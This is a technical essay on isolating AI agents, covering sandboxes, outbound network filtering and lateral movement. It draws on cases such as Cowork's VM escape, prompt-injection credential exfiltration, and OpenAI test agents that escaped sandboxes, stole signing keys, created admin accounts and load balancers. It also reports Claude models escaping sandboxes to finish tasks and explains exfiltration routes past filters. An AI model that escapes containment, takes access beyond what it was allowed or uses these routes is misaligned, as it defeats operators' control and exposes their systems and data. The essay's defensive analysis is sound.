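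Much of this slowdown is too small to notice in an agent. *Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower, while the model took between half a second and three seconds to respond. An agent that mostly waits for its model would hardly slow down, but one that compiles large programs would slow down more because it has to read thousands of files.

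Virtual machines use more of the host's resources. The gVisor project's own security guide calls them the gold standard of isolation but notes that each one reserves part of the host and boots a full kernel. Separate hardware costs even more. If a server can run 100 small virtual machines, giving each agent its own server requires 100 times as many servers, which is hard to justify except for the most dangerous work.

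The drawback of sandboxes that users notice most may be that their tools stop working, which gives them a good reason to turn the sandbox off. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five virtual-machine sandboxes for Macs on 23 things a programming agent might need to do. Two of them passed 19 tests each, and the other three passed 12 each. SideKernel's own developers ran the comparison, and SideKernel was one of the two with the higher score. Some of the lower-scoring products are also meant for other uses.

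### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of its three main agent products. On claude.ai, its chat website, the code that Claude writes runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The code can't access the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another. This design keeps the agent's reach very small, but it also means that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't work directly on files on the user's computer.

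Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine in an operating-system sandbox. The agent can read files, but by default it can write only inside the project folder and has no network access. Most commands can do little harm under those rules, so Claude Code can run them without asking permission, which reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%.

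That figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented. Losing the prompts probably did little harm, since users approved about 93% of them. A more serious weakness is that a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user could get that program to run a command outside the sandbox.

Anthropic accepts this for developers, who can usually tell what a command will do. The office workers who use Claude Cowork often can't, so Anthropic wanted a limit that didn't depend on their judgement. Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own kernel and file system. Anthropic designed it to access only the work folder the user chose and a settings folder. The user can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files without deleting them. A compromised Claude could still ruin the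 files it was allowed to change, but it wasn't meant to have access to the rest of the computer.

### Moving the agent loop outside

At first, the virtual machine also contained the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives the model's next action and carries it out. Unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to make exceptions for the agent.

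The arrangement was safe, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the local plug-in servers, small programs that connect Claude to other software. These were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it updated, and some had to work with programs on the host, such as databases.

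Any code that Claude writes still runs behind the hypervisor. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the loop now reads and writes files in the connected folders and fetches web pages directly from the host. Permission checks in the Cowork application control what it may open. The file and web tools keep working when the virtual machine is down.

Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security. That seems fair for code, which can attack its surroundings in far more ways than a simple file tool can. The claim is less convincing for the file tool. A mistake in the permission checks used to expose only what the virtual machine could access, but now it could expose any file the user's account can open. The plug-in servers aren't isolated at all. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide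 which ones to allow.

### A Linux flaw and a shared disk

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Cowork's virtual machine had access to much more than the chosen folder. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that on Macs the virtual machine had read and write access to the host's whole file system. Only the virtual machine's administrator account was meant to have that access, and the agent's code ran under an ordinary account. But a flaw in Linux let the code gain administrator rights. It could then read and change any file that the Mac's user could, including cloud credentials. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been exposed.

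A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw like this could give an attacker control of the host. Cowork's virtual machine had its own kernel, so an attacker who took over that kernel should have controlled only the virtual machine. The hypervisor doesn't seem to have failed either, because it shared the files it was set up to share. The May description of a virtual machine that can access only its mounted folders was apparently true of the agent's ordinary account, but not of the whole machine.

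Linux's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, more than five weeks before Accomplish AI published its findings. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, though later versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default. People who still run it locally remain exposed unless they change their settings. If the virtual machine shared only the connected folders, an agent that exploited the next kernel flaw would gain very little access that it didn't already have.

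### Home-made parts

Anthropic's engineers concluded from their own incidents that the weakest layer is the one a company builds itself. gVisor and the major hypervisors have survived years of attacks, while the software a company writes to connect them is new and few people have examined it. One example is the proxy that let a hijacked Cowork send files to an attacker's account. Another is Claude Code's network filter, which had a flaw from October 2025 until March 2026. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that Anthropic found and fixed the flaw itself but left it out of the release notes.

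Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* describes how Claude Cowork started its virtual machine from a disk file after checking only that the file existed and had the right version label, so a malicious program on the Mac could have altered the contents undetected. On Windows, researchers at Armadin used weaknesses in the service that manages Cowork's virtual machine to take full control inside the virtual machine and remove its network limits. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not regard this attack as a security issue, because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

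Anthropic has a point, because in both cases the attacker starts on the user's computer and works inwards, whereas a compromised agent starts inside the virtual machine and would have to break out. The cases are better evidence that custom-built parts contain mistakes than that an agent could use those mistakes to escape. This distinction is less reassuring now that plug-in servers run on the host, because a hijacked plug-in would also start on the user's computer.

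The rule also has exceptions. Linux is among the most heavily tested software in the world, yet the flaw in the Mac escape came from Linux.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

An agent can also affect its host without breaking any part of the sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the boundaries of four programming agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or rely on.

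Software projects contain settings files that specify how a code editor builds or tests the project. The editor runs outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions, so an agent that can change these files can choose a command for the editor to run there. An operator who thinks of the project folder as only data would leave the arrow from that folder to the developer's whole machine off a graph of the agent's reach.

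Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security found other gaps. One sandbox blocked only a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete. One agent kept a list of safe commands but checked only a command's name and ignored its options, which can completely change what the command does. Several agents could contact a background service that ran on the host with far more power than they had.

The makers fixed five of the seven problems. Google downgraded the other two, both in Antigravity, because it judged them difficult to exploit.

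Cohen and colleagues are right that an agent's reach includes whatever acts on its files. But their conclusion that an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems was never sandboxed goes too far, since the sandboxes still blocked a great deal of direct damage and each escape needed a particular program on the outside. A stronger sandbox doesn't do much to limit this reach, because an agent on separate hardware still produces code that somebody will eventually run elsewhere.

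The remedies therefore lie mostly outside the sandbox. An operator can run the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent and require approval when the agent changes a file that can start other programs. Such changes should be rare enough for a person to review each one properly.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. A developer who downloaded a stranger's code just to review it could have run the stranger's commands by opening the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it reads the project's settings, which protects only users who check the project before agreeing.

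### Layers that fail separately

It is sensible to plan for any single layer to fail, because an operator can't count on having found every gap in it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and in July 2026 two of OpenAI's test agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on the same day. These cases are some evidence that a capable enough model will get through any single layer, although several of the escapes above depended on gaps that better settings would have closed.

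A second layer helps a lot if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing against a particular attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that defeats both layers. The shared cause adds 0.1% to the chance that both fail. The other 0.9% of failures are independent and add 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as high as before, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the shared cause.

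Adding a third layer with the same shared cause of failure would barely lower the total, which can't fall below 0.1%. Halving the probability of the shared cause would bring the total down to about 0.06% with only two layers. So an operator with two layers should usually look for what they have in common before adding a third.

An operating-system sandbox and the container around it share a kernel, so one flaw in that kernel could defeat both layers. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine. The virtual machine's own kernel enforces four of them, so an agent that gains administrator rights inside the virtual machine could get past all four. Layers can also fail together for less technical reasons, such as when one administrator misunderstands a setting and applies it everywhere.

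Even independent layers of isolation protect less as models get better at finding flaws, so operators still need to fix flaws quickly and keep valuable things off the host.

Since the July incident, OpenAI has required high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It limits their network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. The design assumes that any one workload, service or machine may be compromised, including through a previously unknown flaw.

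OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services its sandboxes can still contact. That work probably matters more than the second set of network rules, because in July the agents got around the network rules through the package store, and two layers of rules that both allow traffic to the same weak service would fail together.

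## Limiting where an agent can connect

A sandbox that keeps an agent's code off the host machine doesn't stop that code from using the network. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for the cloud company Vercel, Tuttle (2026) points out that a hijacked agent doesn't need to escape the sandbox if it can send whatever it can read to an outside server. An open connection also lets it attack other people's computers and receive further instructions.

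Outbound filtering, also called egress filtering, limits the destinations a workload can contact. Operators usually filter with an allowlist, which lists the permitted destinations and blocks everything else. A list of forbidden destinations is easier to evade because an attacker can set up a new address in minutes. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default, whereas a Vercel sandbox has unrestricted internet access until the customer sets a policy, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*.

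### One request on its way out

When an agent inside a small virtual machine tries to download a software package from a public website, an operator can filter the request inside the sandbox, at a proxy, at the edge of the cluster and in the cloud network.

A filter inside the sandbox has the most information because it can examine each request before it is encrypted. It can identify the program making the request, the page requested and the credential used. It could allow a download from a site but block an upload to the same site. However, the filter runs on the same virtual machine as the agent's code, so an agent that gains administrator rights there may be able to turn it off.

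Before the program can connect, it has to look up the numerical address for the website's name. If an operator blocks ordinary connections but not these lookups, the program can still send data out by putting it in the name it looks up. Vercel's firewall refuses lookups for names the customer has not approved, but it leaves lookups unrestricted if the customer approves only ranges of numerical addresses.

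The request then reaches a proxy on the host. Vercel runs its firewall there, outside the virtual machine, so the agent's code can't change it even with full control of the virtual machine. The proxy can identify which sandbox sent the request and check the destination's address. It can also read the website's name, which normally travels unencrypted at the start of a connection, and refuse the connection before the request itself goes out.

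The proxy can't read the rest of an encrypted request, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. It also can't verify that the named website is the one that will answer, because many websites share the same servers and some of those servers don't check that the name matches. Docker, which makes container software, warns of the same limitations in its own sandboxes' proxy. An operator can largely remove both limitations by having the proxy decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again. The proxy then handles secrets in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target.

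Filters at the edge of the cluster can identify which workload is sending traffic, but they usually work with numerical addresses, so they can't identify which website it requested. They can still block every connection from the sandbox except those to the proxy, so that the agent can't go around it. Filters in the cloud network are less precise. They can typically identify only the traffic's destination and the machine or group of machines that sent it, and the operator can use them to cut off the whole group. But they don't depend on the host machine. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox.

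Filters are easy to misconfigure. If a Vercel customer approves one website by name and also approves a range of IP addresses, code in the sandbox can contact any address in that range, even if the site there isn't on the list of names. Similarly, if a rule picks out certain requests to an approved site for special handling, all other requests still go straight to the site unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them.

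### Anthropic's internal exercise

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, which the employee had received in what looked like an ordinary request for help, so the result shows only how reliably that prompt worked.

Claude is fairly good at resisting instructions from strangers. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. That resistance helped little in the exercise, because the instruction came from the user and the model had nothing anomalous to notice.

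Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. That may be too generous, since a careful contractor might ask why a set-up routine needs to upload a file of keys, and a more cautious model might flag the upload. But some legitimate tasks move credentials, for example into a company's password store, and a model often can't tell from an address who owns it. An allowlist doesn't require the model to judge this, because it blocks any unlisted address whatever the reason for the request.

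Hiding the credentials file from Claude would also have worked, even against a leak through an approved address, but a network limit protects secrets that nobody remembered to hide. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files by default, so the sandbox would depend on the network limit in a case like this. The user shouldn't be able to waive that limit, because an employee who agreed to run the prompt would probably approve the connection too.

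Anthropic's staff later posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Limiting outbound connections only on employees' laptops would not have covered those agents.

### Leaks through approved addresses

An allowlist doesn't help if an attacker can collect the data at an approved address. In one case, a malicious file made Claude Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported the flaw in January. The security company PromptArmor says that Johann Rehberger found the flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Anthropic warned Cowork's users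 to watch for suspicious actions, which PromptArmor thought unreasonable for a product aimed at people who aren't programmers.

Cowork's sandbox and allowlist both worked as Anthropic had designed them to. Cowork needed Anthropic's address on the allowlist to use the model, but the same entry also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", rather than as a filter on destinations as it had before, because approving an address permits every function available there.

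Docker's documentation gives another example, in which an operator approves a code-hosting site so that an agent can download software. This also gives the agent access to everything users post there, and the agent could send data out by posting something itself. Before approving a site, an operator should therefore ask what a stranger with an account there could receive from the agent. A site that only publishes documents is much safer than one where anybody can open an account and receive files. Vercel recommends approving narrow, single-purpose addresses whose servers host nothing else.

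Anthropic says that defences inside the model could not have helped here or in the February exercise, because there was nothing anomalous to catch. This is less convincing for Cowork, where the instructions came from a file and included a stranger's key. A model might have noticed at least those two things.

Anthropic's fix is a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, which ties each request to the session that made it. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, because an agent could otherwise use those servers as a relay.

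The proxy runs inside the virtual machine. A proxy on the host would be harder for an agent to tamper with, and it could presumably make the same check, since it would know which virtual machine sent the request. Vercel's firewall does something similar from the host. For sites the customer chooses, it decrypts the request and can replace the credential with the customer's own, so a stranger's key would not normally reach the site. Operators need something like this for most other approved sites, because they can't ask every outside service to issue a token for each agent session.

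An approved server can also leak data without its owner knowing. In October 2026 researchers at the security startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel's filtering that let an agent send data through an approved server to an unapproved one. AIR said it had found no sign of attacks and that Vercel needed time to work out a fix (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

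### OpenAI's new network rules

OpenAI's test agents got out in July through an internal package store that they had permission to contact. Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) had described research systems that blocked outbound connections unless they were on an allowlist, and used private links to other services to keep that list short. The rules varied between workloads, so some may have been looser than this suggests. Even so, blocking connections by default was clearly not enough while an approved service could make connections on an agent's behalf.

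OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk and untrusted workloads from accessing the internet, either directly or through another system. These workloads may use only a cached internet service, which supplies saved copies of pages, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through the service if OpenAI approves their case.

How well a cached service contains an agent depends on what the service will pass on. OpenAI's WebCache service gave some workloads controlled access to internet content. On 26 May, agents using it found six Hugging Face credentials that users had left in public and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, where one agent then set up a small relay. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but it shows that agents could use WebCache to change things on other people's websites as well as to read them.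 A service that only returned pages saved in advance would have prevented this.

OpenAI enforces the rules separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this is meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues proposed counting the unknown flaws an attacker needs, and by that measure reaching the internet should take at least two. In July, one flaw in the package store seems to have been enough to reach it.

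Workloads and compromised services should also be unable to change their own network limits. An outbound filter doesn't help much if an agent can get a credential that lets it create a connection that bypasses the filter. On 19 July, agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. This potentially exposed some internal systems to outsiders. The next day, OpenAI added controls to prevent anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers in that environment.

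A correctly placed filter can still fail if it takes its rules from the wrong source. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a proxy on the developer's computer that adds the developer's real keys to requests from the sandbox. Developers can install agent kits, ready-made configurations written by other people, and approve the destinations that each kit may use a key for. Docker recorded those approvals, but the proxy never checked them and instead used whatever destinations the kit's current version listed.

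The publisher of a kit could therefore have used an update to redirect a developer's key without the developer being prompted again. An update could also add the publisher's own server to the sandbox's allowlist. The log recorded such a connection as allowed but did not show that the proxy had added a key to it. The proxy ran outside the sandbox, as it should, but the publishers it was meant to restrict could change its rules. Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026, and nobody has reported an attack that used it.

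OpenAI's redesign has disrupted its research. On 20 July it initially cut off all outbound access from the research containers, and it later removed the package store from that environment. By 18 August some work had resumed, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", though this also covers stronger sandboxes and other security work. According to its technical report, some of the network changes are still under way.

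Companies that don't test dangerous models have less reason to accept that much disruption, but many have the same weakness. GitLab (2026) points out that any workload that runs code behind an outbound allowlist, including the machines that build and test a company's software, has the same structure that failed at OpenAI.

### Packages, documentation and search

The safest setting is no network access, which can be practical for code that works only on local files. If the agent loop runs outside the sandbox, as it now does in Cowork, the loop can contact the model while the code has no connection. But Tuttle notes that many tasks are impractical without network access, because an agent may need to install packages, copy a code repository, query a database or upload its results.

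Tuttle suggests allowing network access for installing packages during a trusted set-up stage, then closing it before the agent's own code runs. Vercel's customers can change the rules this way without restarting the sandbox. Set-up is still risky because packages often run their own code as they install. An operator can reduce this risk by adding confidential files only after closing the connection. Another drawback is that the agent can't install a package it discovers it needs halfway through. Reopening the connection whenever the agent asks would remove most of the benefit of closing it.

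An internal package store lets the agent install packages at any time. The store would be harder to misuse than OpenAI's was if it had no outside connection and a separate system filled it with approved packages. The agent would then have to wait for any new package, and a malicious one could still get in if nobody spotted it during approval.

Saved copies work fairly well for documentation, since most manuals change slowly. The agent will sometimes read an outdated page, and a saved page can contain hidden instructions, as a live one can. But if the pages were saved in advance, reading them sends nothing outside.

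An agent with live browsing can send data out even when a proxy allows it only to read, because it can put data into the address of the page it requests. If each request can carry 750 bytes this way, a cloud credential fits into a single request, whereas a one-gigabyte database would need about 1.3 million requests, or 15 days at one per second. Limiting the number of requests therefore protects large collections of data but does almost nothing to protect a credential. OpenAI's monitoring of approved connections for unusual volumes has the same limitation, so an operator who permits live browsing has a particularly strong reason to keep credentials out of the sandbox.

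Search leaks less than live browsing if the agent can contact only the search company. The company still receives each query, but an attacker can't normally read it. Opening the results is riskier because they may be on any website. A search service that returns page text from its own saved copies avoids most of this risk, but it misses recent changes and pages it never saved.

An operator can also divide a task that needs both confidential data and the open internet into two sessions. The first searches the web without access to the confidential data and takes notes, and the second uses those notes to work on the confidential files without an internet connection. If a web page hijacks the first session, the notes may contain instructions that hijack the second. The second session could not send the files out, but it could still damage any it has permission to change.

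## Keeping an intruder from moving between internal systems

Limits on internet access don't stop a compromised agent from getting into other systems inside the same company. When an intruder uses access to one system to get into the next, security writers call it lateral movement. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face when they went from one worker to several clusters. Operators try to prevent it by dividing their systems so that an intruder who takes over one part has no access to the others.

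### Divisions and the links between them

A company can put its systems on separate networks, in separate clusters, or in separate cloud accounts that each have their own machines, storage and permissions. It can also give each workload its own identity. Most companies separate test systems, where developers try things out, from production systems, which serve customers. Each of these separations works only under certain conditions, which ordinary conveniences often violate.

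| Division | Condition for it to hold | What often joins the two sides again |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | No identity in one account has rights in the other | A backup or monitoring role that works in every account |
| Networks | No system that both sides can contact will pass on traffic or files | A package store, a VPN key, or a machine connected to both |
| Clusters | Neither cluster stores a credential for the other | One tool that manages access to all clusters |
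| Identities | Each system accepts only tokens meant for it | A shared login, or software that doesn't check who issued a token |
| Test and production | Nothing in the test systems has rights in production | An old application with access to both, or copies of production keys in the test systems |

People usually create these links for good reasons. A backup system needs to read every account to protect all the data, and an engineer who looks after thirty clusters doesn't want thirty logins. But each link also adds a path that an agent could use to get from one system to another.

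One kind of separation between systems can't make up for a gap in another. Suppose two cloud accounts have no network connection between them, but a role in the first has permission to read storage in the second. An agent with that role can read the data through the cloud provider's storage service, which both accounts use, without connecting to the second account's network.

### An old test account at Microsoft

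In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had got into its corporate email. The US and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), the group guessed the password of an old account in a test tenant. A tenant is one organisation's separate directory of users and applications in Microsoft's cloud. The account did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

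The test tenant was separate from the corporate one, but it contained an old application with high-level access to the corporate environment. The intruders took over this application and used it to give mailbox access to applications they had created. SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024) explains that an application approved in a second tenant gets an identity there too, so whoever controls it in the test tenant can act as it in the corporate one.

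TechTarget's *Microsoft* reports that the group accessed a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including some belonging to senior leaders. Nearly two months later, Microsoft announced that the group had also accessed some source code repositories and internal systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry into a different breach.

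Microsoft says that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require the second proof of identity. That would probably have stopped this entry, but an intruder who got into the tenant another way would have reached the same application. Removing the application's corporate access would have protected the email even if the test account had a weak password. Microsoft also advises its customers to look for identities that are no longer used but still have high privileges.

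### One key for many organisations

The inquiry mainly examined an intrusion in May and June 2023 by Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese government. The group got into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and could use it to make its own login tokens, so it didn't need anyone's password.

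Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and for organisations, each with its own signing keys. The 2016 key belonged to the consumer system and should have opened only consumer email. At customers' request, Microsoft provided a single place to look up both systems' valid keys, but it didn't properly update the software that checked tokens for its email service. That software accepted a token signed with either system's key, so a consumer key could open an organisation's mailbox.

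With the key and this flaw, the group could get into essentially any account in Microsoft's hosted email service. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, as well as outside applications that relied on Microsoft's logins. The number of victims therefore reflects whom the group chose to spy on and is a poor measure of how much the key could open.

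Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, but stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It also had no automatic system to alert staff to the age of active keys.

Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key when the inquiry ended in March 2024. Its leading theory was that mistakes had let the key leave the secure signing system, and that the group had found it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account. The inquiry found no evidence of this, but the group did compromise an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised the engineer's device when Microsoft bought the engineer's company and provided corporate credentials. An acquisition can therefore join two companies' systems before anyone has checked either one for intruders.

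The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends several ways to limit what a stolen key can do, each of which at least one large cloud provider already uses:

- A separate signing key for each customer would confine a theft to that customer.
- Automatic replacement every month or so would limit how long a stolen key works. If the group took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, monthly replacement would have made it useless well over a year before the attack.
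- A provider can also record every token it issues and reject any token that isn't on record, even if the signature is valid.

The record of issued tokens seems the strongest of these defenses against forgery, because it works even if the thief uses a stolen key immediately. But it can't cover outside services that rely on the provider's logins, and it would presumably fail against an intruder who controlled the issuing system and could add forged tokens to the record.

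### Why signing keys and control-plane rights matter most

Suppose a company has 20 systems, each with its own set of identities. An intruder using ordinary stolen credentials needs a different credential for each system. But if one key signs the tokens for all 20, an intruder with that key can make a valid token for any identity on any of them. Separate networks might still limit the intruder's movement, unless the systems that control network access accept the same tokens.

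Control-plane rights are just as powerful, because they let an intruder change the boundaries between systems. An intruder who can grant permissions can give itself a role in another account, and one who can change network settings can open a route between two networks. In a cluster, an intruder with full administrator rights can start a workload that controls the machine it runs on and everything else on that machine.

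These rights can look harmless in a list. Andy Robbins, who co-created a tool for mapping permissions, told The Stack that if the old test application in the Midnight Blizzard breach had one particular right to grant permissions, it could have given itself full control of Microsoft's corporate tenant. Robbins inferred this from Microsoft's published guidance, so it describes what the application may have been able to do. An administrator who reviewed only which applications could read email would not have noticed such a right.

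One precaution is to keep signing keys in a separate system that signs tokens on request but never gives out the keys. An intruder who takes over a program allowed to request signatures can still get tokens signed, but only until the operator shuts the program off. With a copied key, the intruder could keep making tokens until the operator replaced the key.

The control plane needs similar separation from agents. Podala Narasimha recommends that a central platform team own the settings that link an agent's identity to its cloud permissions. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own part of the cluster might be able to give itself more cloud access.

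### Shared services as bridges

A shared service can connect systems that an operator has otherwise separated. OpenAI's package store, for example, connected closed sandboxes to the internet. Horatau (2026) calls this arrangement "just bad design" in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. That seems fair for tests of hacking ability but a little harsh as a judgment of package stores in general, since they keep workloads from having to contact public sites directly.

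A shared service also links the workloads that use it. An operator can block direct connections between all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 workloads, but if they all use one package store, an agent in one workload that takes over the store may be able to reach any of the others through it.

Agents at OpenAI came close to doing this. From 9 July, they used a previously unknown flaw to make the store save their own container image (the packaged set of files from which a container starts) under a trusted image's name. Any workload that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version and run it. A firewall would not have stopped this, because downloading images was a normal use of the store. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload downloaded the altered image.

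A workload can detect an altered image by requesting it by its digest, a long number calculated from the image's contents. If the contents change, the digest changes too, so the workload can reject the substitute. This protects only against altered files. To limit the other risks, the operator should assume that any workload that can contact the store can also reach everything the store can reach.

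### Movement inside OpenAI on 19 July

On 19 July, agents in separate test runs moved through OpenAI's research systems. In one run, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to escape a package store container and take control of the machine that ran it.

Agents stole the store's signing key on 13 July and left an encrypted copy, along with the means to decrypt it, in a part of the store that anyone inside could read without logging in. Agents in another run, using a different unreleased model, later decrypted the key and made themselves an administrator token. They didn't need a hidden program or a surviving account in the store, because they could use the key to make a new token at any time.

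According to OpenAI, agents reached the following that day:

- control of a machine that hosted the package store
- administrator access to the store itself
- administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster, where they started a workload with access to its host machine
- a copy of a worker machine's disk
- tokens for the system that builds and tests software for the research environment
- tokens for the cloud service that manages identities and permissions
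- 956 secrets in a cloud secrets store, including the package store's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool
- the live target systems in a hacking test, which some agents took over

The agents had both signing keys and control-plane rights by then, so few divisions inside the research environment could have contained them for long. Installing the Linux update would have closed one route, but the agents with the signing key had another. OpenAI says customer data and its products were unaffected, so the division between research and products seems to have held, though the agents may have had little reason to cross it because they were still trying to complete a test.

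### Removing, replacing or isolating a bridge

Before removing the package store from its research containers, OpenAI disabled 311 of the store's repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It also started fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. A rebuild is sensible after an intruder has had administrator rights, because nobody can be sure of finding everything the intruder changed.

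OpenAI's options for the remaining services (replacing, isolating or restricting them) suit different cases. An operator can replace a service if something less connected would do the same job, such as a package store that can't open outside connections. If workloads need the full service, the operator can isolate it by giving each group of workloads its own copy, so a compromised copy exposes only one group. Restricting a service by turning off functions nobody needs takes less work, but it leaves the connection in place. OpenAI had restricted the package store this way just before agents got out through it on 8 July.

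Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports that some security experts think tests of the most capable hacking models may need a fully cordoned-off environment. This would probably have protected Hugging Face, but most of the movement on 19 July was between OpenAI's own systems, so the environment would also need internal divisions. Staff would also need a safe way to bring software in and take results out.

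### A Kubernetes design that treats the agent as an untrusted tenant

A cloud provider has to assume that some of its customers, or tenants, will attack the others. Podala Narasimha applies the same assumption to agents in the October 2026 Kubernetes design that keeps credentials in separate tool servers. The design assumes that an attacker already controls every action the agent chooses. It has seven layers of technical limits:

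1. separate identities for agents and tools
2. permissions, with checks on the content of each request
3. sandboxes for code that agents write
4. network allowlists
5. a gateway between agents and their tools
6. secrets kept out of the agent's view
7. detection of unusual behaviour

The content checks fill a gap in Kubernetes' ordinary permissions, which can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running but can't then stop it from setting the number to zero and shutting the program down. In the design, the gateway and a separate rule in the cluster's control interface both reject requests for zero copies. The rule would still block such a request from an agent that used a stolen token to bypass the gateway.

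Another rule stops anyone from starting a workload that can control its host machine or access the host's disk. Agents started such workloads at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. The rule covers only the parts of the cluster that hold agents, their tools and their sandboxes, so an agent with rights elsewhere in the cluster could start one there.

The gateway is itself a shared service that every agent can contact, and it leads to the tool servers that can change the cluster. Its position is rather like that of OpenAI's package store. Podala Narasimha treats the gateway as trusted and acknowledges that flaws in such components are a remaining risk. Each tool server has only narrow permissions, which would limit the damage.

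The rule in the control interface should also act as a second check if the gateway fails, but the paper's sample version might not. It covers only requests from the agents' accounts, whereas in the full design the tool servers make the changes from their own accounts. An operator who copied the sample unchanged could therefore lose the second check. Elsewhere, the paper says that such rules should cover both kinds of account.

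The paper's evaluation consists of four attacks worked through in theory and a table that matches ten threats to the layers. It includes no measurements. In one of the attacks, an attacker writes a line in a program's log that tells the agent to shut down a shop's checkout system. The paper concludes that the attack would have to get past three independent checks. One is the separation between an agent that reads the log and another that plans changes, which may fail if the planning agent believes a misleading summary. The other two checks are outside the model and would fail together if the same person misunderstood what both should forbid.

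The only performance figures are a few limits published by cloud providers. For example, Microsoft warns that one of its network filters may slow down when a workload makes more than about 1,000 requests per second. Few agents would come near that limit, so it is little help in estimating how much the whole design would slow them down.

### Build-and-release systems

A build-and-release system tests a proposed change to a program, packages the result and installs the new version. It runs code that developers submit, and it often holds the credentials needed to change production systems. An agent that can submit code may therefore be able to run that code with much greater rights than the agent itself has. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* calls this privilege amplification.

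Suppose an agent works in a sandbox with no access to production but can edit a project's tests. The agent adds a test that looks for credentials, and the build system runs it on a machine that has the production keys. The sandbox has worked as intended, and the agent has only submitted a file, which is part of its job.

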